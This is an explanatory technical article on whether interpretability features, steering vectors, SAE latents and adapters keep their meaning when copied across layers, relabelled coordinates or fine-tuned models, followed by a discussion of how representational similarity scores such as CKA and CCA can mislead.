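# Whether learned features keep their meaning when copied, moved, or fine-tuned

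## What a feature is, and what keeping its meaning would require

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers look inside a network for patterns of numbers that match something a person can name, such as French text or a harmful request, and label each pattern with that name. Good labels take work to establish, so researchers reuse them. They take a labelled pattern from one layer and use it in another layer, in a different network, or in a later version of the same network, usually keeping the label. Whether the label is still true after the move depends partly on engineering and partly on what makes a label like "French text" true of a list of numbers.

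### Activations, directions and dictionaries

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this list has 2,304 entries.

A layer adds to the activation it receives. Its attention module moves information between tokens, its MLP (a small network) works on one token at a time, and both add their results to a running total, the residual stream, from which every later layer reads. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after n layers as

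hₙ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attnₙ + MLPₙ)

where h₀ is the list of numbers the network starts from for that token. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.)

The usual way to find a concept in this sum is to look for a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives their dot product, which measures how far the activation points in that direction. This method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, with one direction φ per concept and the weight α giving the concept's strength. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including concepts spread over several interacting subspaces. Their definition of a feature doesn't specify its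 shape, but it requires that the feature's activation predict the concept and have some causal bearing on it. People still mostly copy directions, because a direction is a short list of numbers that anyone can save to a file.

Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1. For example, the cosine similarity of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is about 0.71. Networks seem to hold many more features than an activation has entries, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and small overlaps between unrelated features are normal.

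A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a whole dictionary of directions without anyone supplying labels. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, set it out in two equations, here with h for the activation and z for the code:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activation into a much longer list z, the sparse code, in which almost every entry is zero. The function σ sets weak responses to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the few entries that remain. In the standard version, training the SAE minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which penalises both bad reconstruction and using many entries at once.

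Each entry of z is a latent, and each latent has two vectors. The dot product of row i of W_enc with the activation, plus an offset, determines whether latent i is active. Column i of W_dec is the vector that latent i adds to the reconstruction. Training doesn't force these two vectors to be the same, so "copy the feature into the other model" could mean copying either vector or both.

The unexplained variance measures how much the dictionary misses. It is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. A value of 0.2 means that the reconstruction loses a fifth of the variation.

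When the concept is known beforehand, a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier on activations, instead of using a dictionary. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses the simplest kind, a direction w that scores an activation h by the dot product w·h. One of its probes separates positive from negative Yelp reviews. The standard measure of such a probe is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 ranks nine in ten such pairs correctly, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

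A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common way to compute one is to take a difference of means, such as the average activation on positive reviews minus the average on negative ones. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model writes should make the text more favourable. The direction of an SAE latent can also be used as a steering vector. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes picking a latent by comparing positive and negative examples, then adding its direction, scaled by a chosen strength, to the hidden state.

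Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on narrower data. It turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to give W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 LoRA trains 65,536 numbers. With or without LoRA, fine-tuning changes the effective weights around an existing feature, and the feature may drift.

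### Input role, output role and label

A feature's input role is what makes it active, and its output role is what it changes in later computation and in the model's output text. Often the two don't match at all. For example, a latent that is active on French text may not push the model towards French.

Arad and colleagues measured this in Gemma 2. For each latent, they projected its written direction directly onto the model's vocabulary and took the 20 tokens it most promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear in that list. The output score is how much the highest-ranked token from the list gains in rank and probability when the latent is amplified on a neutral prompt. A latent in layer 8 that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it slightly has no effect, but amplifying it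 strongly makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produces a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

The "hair" latent still has an input role despite its input score of zero. It is presumably active on words that tend to come before "hair", and the zero only means that those words aren't "hair" itself. With that caveat, the scores follow a strong pattern across layers. Among 100 random latents per layer, those in the first half of the network had high input scores and near-zero output scores, and those in the last third had the opposite. Hardly any latents scored high on both.

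Directions that researchers fit to a known concept show a milder version of the same split. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous family of directions, ranging from the plain difference of means to a version corrected for how much examples of the same class vary among themselves. The correction helps a probe because it discounts noisy directions. They compared the family at a fixed side effect on unrelated text, so that no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, in three models from different companies, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

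*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports 15 model-concept pairs in which a direction separates examples of a concept well, but adding it pushes the model away from the concept. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), however, probes restricted to directions with a large effect on later layers steered much better than ordinary probes and detected concepts almost as well, with a median accuracy of 90.4% against 93.8%. Most of the information those probes needed for detection was therefore available in directions the network responds to.

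The third element, the label, is a researcher's description and is not part of the network. An invented example shows how the three can stop matching. Suppose latent 4112 in some dictionary is active on French text, adding its written direction makes the model continue in French, and a researcher has labelled it "French text".

Now suppose a company fine-tunes the early layers on restaurant menus, and the latent becomes active on English sentences containing "sauté" or "au gratin" as well. The dictionary is unchanged, but the same row of W_enc is now applied to activations that the earlier layers compute differently. Adding the latent's direction still produces French and the researcher's label is the same, so only the input role has changed. Suppose instead that the company trains only the later layers, teaching them to answer in English whatever the language of the question. The latent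 still detects French as well as before, but adding its direction no longer produces French. Or suppose the network stays the same, but a second researcher looks at more examples, finds that the latent was active on Catalan all along, and renames it.

That last kind of change is easy to mistake for one of the others. Barez and colleagues describe a known fault of SAEs called absorption, in which a latent for words starting with S stays inactive on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Someone who notices this failure only after moving the latent to a new model could easily think the move caused it.

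### Three tests for meaning

Part of the trouble is that the word "feature" is ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to single neurons, directions and nodes in a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) identifies a deeper ambiguity between the vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, and the content, what that state represents. Here the 2,304 numbers are the vehicle and French text is the content. An exact copy of the numbers has the same vehicle but may not have the same content.

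Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* collects three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science for what gives a vehicle its content, and proposes an experimental test for each.

The criterion of information is the oldest and the easiest to meet. Smoke carries information about fire because seeing smoke makes fire less surprising. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the standard measure, mutual information: I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the average surprise in X and H(X|Y) is the average surprise left once Y is known. If X and Y are independent, their mutual information is zero. Harding's test is whether a trained probe can predict the property on inputs it has not seen.

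Carrying information about a property is a weak requirement for representing it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that a network's internal representations contain the same amount of information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. By that measure, the raw text represents its own grammar as well as any layer does. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the loosest notion of representation, under which a person's heart rate represents their excitement. It also describes a middle position, which requires the information to be in a format that some plausible decoder, usually a linear one, could read. The signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but only a very elaborate decoder could extract it.

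The criterion of use is stricter because it requires the system to rely on the information to do its task. Harding's test is to remove only that information from the activation and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural changes the probabilities to 50% each, the model was using it. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the intervention has broken something else. Even a clean result leaves questions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does, and they note that when researchers knock out attention heads, later components can partly compensate.

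The third criterion is that a state with content should be able to misrepresent things. Harding's example is BERT, an older language model, rejecting the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, one would edit the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving everything else unchanged, and check whether the model now accepts the sentence. An account based only on information has trouble explaining such errors. Baker and colleagues use the case of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image and make them reach to the wrong side. The wearer's visual system carries as much information about the scene as anyone's, but it is natural to say that it misrepresents where things are. Errors are even harder to account for with the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information because, as *Does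 ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so.

Yetman does not keep all three requirements. Yetman's four conditions, which together suffice for representation, draw on information and use but do not include misrepresentation. Yetman also does not tie content to success. A map of Toronto is still a map of Toronto even if its owner reads it with the compass reversed and reliably gets lost. The example does show that the same vehicle produces different behaviour when a different procedure uses it. That fits the broader view in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) that a state's content depends on its place in a working system, including its upstream causes and downstream effects.

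### Why the accounts disagree about a copy

Suppose a researcher runs model A on a thousand sentences, half of them French, saves the activations from one layer, and pastes each into the same layer of model B, which has the same width. On the information account, nothing is lost, because the pasted vectors are the same numbers and a probe for French that worked in A works equally well on them. If the researcher shuffled the entries of every vector in the same way, a newly trained probe would still detect French just as well.

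On the use account, whether the copied feature keeps its meaning depends on what B does with it. B's later layers were trained on B's own activations, whose axes need not line up with A's, so they may compute nothing meaningful from the pasted numbers. In that case the vectors still contain information about French, but B does not use it, and the feature has lost its function.

A copied direction can also steer a model well but detect nothing. Adding a direction from A might push B into French, even though B's own activations barely vary along that direction when B processes French. Under Harding's criteria, which require both information and use, the direction would not have the content "French text" in B, but it might under a theory that is based only on downstream effects.

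Errors are useful evidence here. We can paste an activation from A's processing of a French sentence into B while B is processing an English one. If B then mistakenly answers as if the question had been in French, its later layers must be treating the pasted vector much as A's did. If the output is noise, no such conclusion follows.

Baker and colleagues say that the stricter notions aren't more correct than the looser ones and that they serve different projects. Safety monitoring is a good case for a looser notion, one that requires information but not use. A monitor is a classifier that someone attaches from outside the model to raise an alarm, so the monitor is what uses the information. If a direction reliably separates harmful requests from harmless ones, the alarm works even if the model's own later layers never use that direction. Information is also much easier to test for than use.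 A probe needs labelled examples and a held-out set, whereas Harding's test for use requires an edit that lowers the information for every plausible probe and disturbs no other property, which real experiments can only approximate.

But information that the network doesn't use can't help us explain or control its behaviour, and it may not survive further training. If the network doesn't depend on a correlation, training can erase it without making the model worse at its task, so nothing in the training would prevent this.

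What counts as keeping a feature's meaning therefore depends on how the feature is used. For a monitor, the same kinds of input must still produce the same scores, and the alarm threshold must still be correct. A steering vector must still produce the same change in behaviour, at a strength that doesn't damage the rest of the output. An explanation such as "the model refused because it recognised a harmful request" holds in the new model only if the feature still responds to harmful requests, still produces refusals, and the recognition still leads to the refusal.

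## Why a copied direction depends on the model's coordinates

Two networks can give the same output on every input and still store their activations as different lists of numbers. We can build such a pair by changing the axes of one network's residual stream and adjusting its weights to match. A direction that works in the original network will usually fail when copied into the altered one. This is the simplest way for a copy to fail, and we can work out exactly why it happens.

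### A quarter turn in two dimensions

Suppose a network's activations have two entries, and for some input the activation is (3, 1). A later layer reads it by taking its dot product with the weight vector (1, 0), which gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. Suppose this reading measures how French the text is.

Now suppose we rotate every vector a quarter turn anticlockwise, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). The activation becomes (−1, 3) and the weight becomes (0, 1). The reading is −1 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3, the same as before. The earlier layers must also change so that they write the rotated activation. For example, a layer that used to add (1, 0) to the residual stream must add (0, 1) instead. Once we adjust every layer this way, the new network computes exactly what the old one did.

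Suppose a researcher has a steering vector, (2, 0), from the old network. Adding it there moves the activation from (3, 1) to (5, 1) and raises the reading from 3 to 5. If the researcher copies it into the new network without turning it, the activation moves from (−1, 3) to (1, 3) and the reading stays at 3. The turned vector, (0, 2), moves the activation to (−1, 5) and raises the reading to 5. Probes have the same problem. The old probe direction, (1, 0), gives the new activation a score of −1 instead of 3.

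Using the copy without turning it can still do harm. Adding (2, 0) in the new network has the same effect as adding (0, −2) in the old one. If another layer used the second entry of the old activation to measure politeness, the researcher who wanted more French gets ruder text instead.

The same thing works in any number of dimensions. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that QᵀQ is the identity. Rotations are of this kind, and so are reflections. Then (Qw)·(Qh) = wᵀQᵀQh = w·h, so turning a weight vector and an activation together leaves the reading unchanged. In a transformer, every matrix W_in that reads from the residual stream becomes W_in Qᵀ, and every matrix W_out that writes to it becomes QW_out. A layer that used to add W_out σ(W_in h) now adds

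QW_out σ(W_in QᵀQh) = QW_out σ(W_in h)

which is the old contribution, turned. The nonlinear function σ receives the same numbers as before, so it causes no trouble.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter model. The model's loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by far less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

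So the list (2, 0) raises the French reading in one network but doesn't change it in another network that behaves identically. Therefore, no rule could determine what a vector means from its numbers alone. We also need to know which weights write the activations and which read them. This holds even if we only require a feature to carry information, because the old probe direction no longer picks out French text in the turned network.

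The readers matter within a single network too. In the example, the vector (2, 7) raises the French reading exactly as much as (2, 0) does, because the weight (1, 0) ignores the second entry. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that infinitely many steering vectors at one layer have equivalent effects on behaviour, because many directions don't affect the model's output. So if two steering vectors have the same effect, that is weak evidence that they represent the same thing.

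### Which relabellings transformers allow

Elhage and colleagues could use any rotation because they had simplified the model's normalisation. A transformer usually rescales the activation before each attention module or MLP. Llama and Qwen models do this with RMSNorm, which divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by its own learned number, called a gain. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing.

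A rotation doesn't change an activation's length, so it doesn't affect the division, but it can cause a problem for the gains, which rescale each entry separately. Suppose the two gains are 2 and 1. A quarter turn only swaps the two entries and flips one sign, so we can swap the gains and everything still works. An eighth of a turn blends the two entries, so the correct rescaling would have to blend them too, which separate gains can't do.

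Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that under RMSNorm the allowed orthogonal relabellings are the signed permutations, which put the entries in any order and flip the sign of any of them. An activation with d entries has 2ᵈ × d! of these. (If two entries had equal gains in every normalisation step, we could also rotate them into each other. Sweeney checked five public models and found up to 345 entries sharing a gain within one step, but no pair that matched in all of them.)

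LayerNorm allows fewer relabellings because it subtracts the mean. The activation (3, 1) has mean 2, which leaves (1, −1). If we flip the sign of the second entry, we get (3, −1), which has mean 1 and leaves (2, −2) instead of the correct (1, 1). Flipping both signs gives (−3, −1), which correctly leaves (−1, 1). LayerNorm allows only reorderings, with or without flipping every sign, so the quarter turn from the example works under RMSNorm but not under LayerNorm.

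Sweeney confirmed this on real models. Allowed relabellings of seven models changed their output scores by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2 changed its output scores by as much as 105.8.

General rotations become possible again if we first move the gains out of the normalisation step. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each gain into the matrices that read the normalised activation. For LayerNorm, it also builds the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the residual stream. The network still computes the same function, but the normalisation step now only divides the activation by a single number, so any rotation is allowed.

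One compression method rotates a model's activations so that the least important directions come last, then deletes those directions. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to help store models in 4-bit numbers. So people make rotated copies of real models, and anyone using an existing steering vector in one would have to rotate the vector first.

### What a wrong relabelling costs

Sweeney measured the damage with a LoRA adapter, the small set of weight changes that LoRA fine-tuning produces. With the adapter, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, correctly classified 94.5% of 872 test film reviews as positive or negative. Sweeney then relabelled the original model with a random signed permutation, recorded the permutation, and moved the adapter into the relabelled model in several ways.

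| How the adapter moved | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Reordered, signs ignored | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Reordered, with signs | 0.944 | 0.950 |

With the full relabelling, the adapter worked as well as it had in its own model (0.945 and 0.944 differ by a single review). When the relabelling put every entry in the right place but ignored the signs, the adapter was useless in Qwen and kept about a quarter of its benefit in TinyLlama. The two wrong methods rank differently in the two models, but this probably doesn't mean much because each model had only one adapter and one relabelling.

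It may seem odd that getting the order right helps so little. A random relabelling flips about half of the signs. If v is the correctly moved vector and s lists the signs, each +1 or −1, then the cosine similarity between v and the version without sign flips is

(s₁v₁² + s₂v₂² + …) / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

When the vector is spread over many entries, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel and the result is close to zero. We would expect the same from two unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions.

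Steering vectors follow the same rule. Sweeney moved vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal from TinyLlama into copies of the model with relabelled coordinates, including their signs. The vectors' effects on the output matched the originals to within 0.00003, but their ten largest entries were in almost entirely different positions. On average, at most 0.05 of the ten positions overlapped. A claim like "refusal depends on coordinates 17 and 203" is therefore about one particular set of weights. SAEs can be moved in the same way if both the encoder and the decoder change, and each latent is then active on exactly the same inputs as before.

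The algebra guarantees that the correct transfers succeed, so what we learn from the experiments is how large the failure is when someone uses the wrong coordinates.

### Models trained separately

Researchers rarely have a record of how the coordinates of two real models correspond. They can't infer the correspondence from the models' outputs, because relabelling a model's coordinates doesn't change its outputs, so they have to estimate it from activations.

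Sweeney runs both models on the same text and measures how strongly each coordinate in one correlates with each coordinate in the other. An algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total correlation, ignoring signs at this stage. A coordinate with a flipped sign has a strong negative correlation with its true partner, so matching on positive correlation would miss that pair. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a known relabelling, matching on the absolute value found all of the pairs, while matching on positive correlation found about half.

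For separately pretrained models, this procedure finds few matching coordinates. Sweeney kept a match only if the coordinate had the same partner and the same sign across encyclopedia articles, maths problems and programming problems. Between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, 28 of 896 coordinates passed (3.1%). Between the 1.5B versions, 15 of 1,536 passed (1.0%), and between two TinyLlama pretraining runs, 10 of 2,048 did (0.5%).

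These few matches seem to be real. Ten of the 28 pairs in the smallest Qwen models had opposite signs. Sweeney pushed a coordinate up by eight standard deviations in one model and its partner down by as much in the other, and the resulting changes in the two models' outputs had an average correlation of 0.185. Pushing the partner up instead gave −0.010, and using a random coordinate gave 0.022. The correlation of 0.185 is well above chance, but far below what we would expect if the two coordinates had the same effect.

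Training treats coordinates unequally, which could produce more agreement between models, but the network doesn't depend on this. Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer of their model had unusually large values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates. They suspect the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the size of its updates separately for every weight. When they trained models with random rotations built in between the layers and the residual stream, the unusual values disappeared from the stream and the models learned just as well.

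Separately trained models may have the same features but differ by a general rotation, which one-to-one matching would miss. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues for this using nine copies of Pythia-70m, a very small language model, each trained from a different random seed. At most layers, an SAE from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would have. After one fitted rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of the variation.

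However, a rotation could improve reconstruction a lot without matching the features. In a toy model that McCann also studied, an SAE explained 94 to 98% of the variation in random noise when the noise had the same mean and covariance as the activations. A more direct test is whether each latent is active on the same inputs in both copies. With the rotation, the average correlation rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, so the rotation recovers part of each latent's input role but not most of it.

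The result also may not hold for models that differ by more than a random seed. Between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, Sweeney's best rotation explained only 15% of the variation on new text. An unrestricted linear map, the kind researchers fit to transfer features between models, explained 47%.

### Models that share a base

The relabelling argument shows that a network with the same behaviour and different coordinates could exist, but not that fine-tuning produces one. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes them a little at a time, so there is no obvious reason why it would swap the roles of two coordinates.

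Sweeney's measurements suggest that further training mostly doesn't rearrange a model's coordinates. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by training Qwen2.5-1.5B further on mathematics, and 96.2% of coordinates in one model still best matched the same coordinate in the other. The figure was 100% between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, SmolLM2-360M and Llama-3.2-1B. The few apparent exceptions in the maths model may well be noise. In one sample of text, 29 coordinates seemed to have flipped sign, but none of those flips appeared in all four samples that Sweeney tried.

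The pattern is reliable enough to identify a model's parent. All of the coordinates of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched those of its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while only 0.2% matched those of the older Qwen2-1.5B.

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) found something similar using only weights. They multiply each layer's reading and writing matrices together and compare the products between models entry by entry, which works only if the two residual streams use the same coordinates. On small test models, their score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from unrelated models. Other models were trained from scratch to imitate another model's outputs, which other researchers would call distillation. The score classed these as unrelated to the models they imitated. A model seems to get its coordinates from the weights it inherits rather than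 from the behaviour it learns to imitate.

But a coordinate's meaning can change even when its position doesn't. In the comparison of Qwen2.5-1.5B with its maths version, the best match for a coordinate in one model was usually the coordinate with the same number in the other. The median correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.30, however, so they often had quite different values on the same text.

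Sweeney also moved tools between these two models without changing their coordinates. In the maths model, a sentiment steering vector from the base model had 69% of the effect of one made in the maths model itself. A vector moved the other way had 65% of the effect of one made in the base model. A review-classifying adapter from the maths model raised the base model's accuracy from 0.549 to 0.844, but one from the base model raised the maths model's accuracy only from 0.630 to 0.654.

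A bad estimate of how coordinates correspond can easily look like a loss of meaning, as another steering test shows. Sweeney randomly relabelled the coordinates of nine copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned them, and then moved sentiment vectors between them using correspondences estimated from activations. After 1,500 training steps, matching each final model directly to its starting point mapped only 11.4% of coordinates correctly between copies, and the moved vectors had 18.4% of the effect of vectors made in the target model. Matching checkpoints two steps apart and chaining the results mapped 91.1% of coordinates correctly, and the vectors kept 80.5% of the effect.

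The recorded starting map was still correct for every coordinate after training, so the difference between 18.4% and 80.5% came from the estimates, which used only about 500 tokens of text. About 34,000 tokens were enough for direct matching to get every coordinate right for one pair of copies after 200 steps. The remaining fifth of the steering effect may have been lost partly to errors in the map and partly to real changes in the models.

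The SAE is the clearest example of a loss that a change in coordinates probably doesn't explain. It was trained on the base model, and its unexplained variance was 0.30 there and 0.67 on the maths model. A new SAE trained on the maths model reached 0.33, so the maths model's activations weren't much harder to reconstruct. The axes had stayed almost entirely in place, and when Sweeney tried to correct the coordinates before applying the old SAE, its unexplained variance rose to 0.82 with a reordering and 1.12 with a general rotation.

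## What representational similarity scores show

Researchers can compare two networks without first working out how their coordinates correspond. They run both networks on the same inputs and check whether inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. Several scores reduce this comparison to a single number, and people often cite a high score as evidence that the two networks have learned the same features.

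### Three kinds of score

Suppose we run n inputs through two networks and collect the activations from one layer of each in tables X and Y. Row i of both tables comes from the same input, but the tables can have different numbers of columns. We then subtract each column's mean.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its linear version is

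CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The top line is the same as the sum of (xᵢ·xⱼ)(yᵢ·yⱼ) over all pairs of inputs i and j. So CKA is high when the pairs of inputs with large dot products in one network also have large dot products in the other. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A common score is the average of the squared correlations. SVCCA does the same after discarding the directions in which the activations vary least. It keeps enough directions to explain a fixed share of the variation, such as 99%.

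Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the k inputs closest to each input. If Nₖ(i) is that set of neighbours for input i, the score is

(1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖˣ(i) ∩ Nₖʸ(i)| / k

which is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common.

### A worked example

A small example uses four requests: a harmful and a harmless one in French, then a harmful and a harmless one in English. In network A their activations are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) respectively, so the first entry is positive for French and the second is positive for harm. XᵀX has 36 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √(36² + 4²) = √1312.

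Network B is network A after the quarter turn from the previous section. YᵀX now has the entries 36 and −4, ‖YᵀX‖² is 1312, and CKA is 1312/1312 = 1.

Network C keeps the French entry, but its second entry is positive for long requests, which are the first and the last. Its activations are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, −1) and (−3, 1), and no direction in them correlates with harm. The only nonzero entry in YᵀX is 36, so CKA is 1296/1312, or about 0.99.

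Network D has both of A's features but swaps their sizes, giving (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Both nonzero entries of YᵀX are 12, so CKA is 288/1312, or 0.22.

| Score against A | Unaffected by | C (harm lost) | D (both kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 0.5 | 1 |
| SVCCA, keeping 90% of variation | Invertible linear maps, if the same directions survive the cut | 1 | 0 |
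| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | Rotation, uniform scaling, and any other change that keeps the same neighbours | 1 | 0 |

Three of the four scores rate the network that lost the harm feature as more similar to A than the network that kept it. For CKA, we can see why by rewriting the formula in terms of principal components, the directions in which activations vary most:

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

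Here λᵢ is the amount of variation along component i of X, and uᵢ lists the inputs' scores on that component, scaled to length 1. μⱼ and vⱼ are the same quantities for Y. In network A, harm has a ninth as much variation as French. Because the formula multiplies the two networks' variations, harm contributes 16 to the total and French contributes 1296.

The CKA formula doesn't use the weights that read the activations. A later layer could multiply the harm entry by 50 and use it to decide whether to refuse, and CKA would be the same. The formula also sums over all pairs of components, so we can't tell from the score which direction in one network corresponds to which in the other. In network B, harm has moved to the first entry and changed sign, but the score only shows that some rotation and rescaling would line up the two sets of activations.

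CCA gets the toy example right because it gives every direction the same weight, but this doesn't help much with real networks. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score unaffected by invertible linear maps is useless once the activations have at least as many entries as there are inputs. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 entries, so on 1,000 sentences CCA would show a near-perfect match with almost any other network of that width.

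### Checks against known answers

One way to check a similarity score is to compare two networks with the same design but different random seeds. For each layer in one network, the score should be highest for the layer in the same position in the other. When Kornblith and colleagues ran this check on ten small image classifiers, CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA.

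CKA does much worse on some other designs. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) repeated the test with ten networks each of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-Ti, a small transformer for images. CKA found the right layer 96% of the time in ResNet-18 but only 35% of the time in ViT-Ti.

Finding the right layer is also a fairly easy test, because a score can pass it using only the largest directions. Kornblith and colleagues found that the last hidden layers of two of their ten-class image classifiers shared a subspace of about 10 out of 64 dimensions.

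Functional benchmarks are a harder test. They check whether a score changes when a network's behaviour changes and stays the same when it doesn't. Balogh and Jelasity cite two such benchmarks, by Ding and colleagues (2021) and Hayne and colleagues (2024), on which CKA and the CCA scores often fail. Some changes that badly damage a network's predictions hardly affect the scores, while others that don't alter its behaviour affect them a lot. In Ding and colleagues' benchmark, the measure that did best was the distance left between two sets of activations after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. But in Balogh and Jelasity's layer test, it was right only 19% of the time on ResNet-18.

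In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out that similar-looking activations can lead to different outputs, and that networks with similar outputs can have quite different activations.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim based on such scores. It argues that networks trained on different data, tasks, and even kinds of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

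Huh and colleagues measured neighbour overlap among 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the pictures.

Their theoretical argument concerns a learner that has to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under ideal conditions, its dot products end up as

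f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

where P(a | b) is the probability of seeing a near b. The right-hand side depends only on which events in the world tend to occur together. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, an image learner and a text learner should therefore arrive at the same dot products. Huh and colleagues say themselves that the real world isn't like this, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

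"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges that the similarity it found between vision and language models was small. The highest overlap in nearest neighbours was 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per input, that is an average of fewer than two in common, although chance would give a score of about 0.01.

### Tests of the hypothesis in 2026

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says nobody agrees on what models are converging to. Much of the dispute depends on how researchers measure convergence.

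Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons bigger models can score higher without being more similar. First, CKA between unrelated activations is above zero, and it rises as the activations get wider relative to the number of inputs. Second, researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, they shuffled which caption went with which picture, recomputed the best score many times, and counted only the amount by which the real pairing's score exceeded the shuffled baseline.

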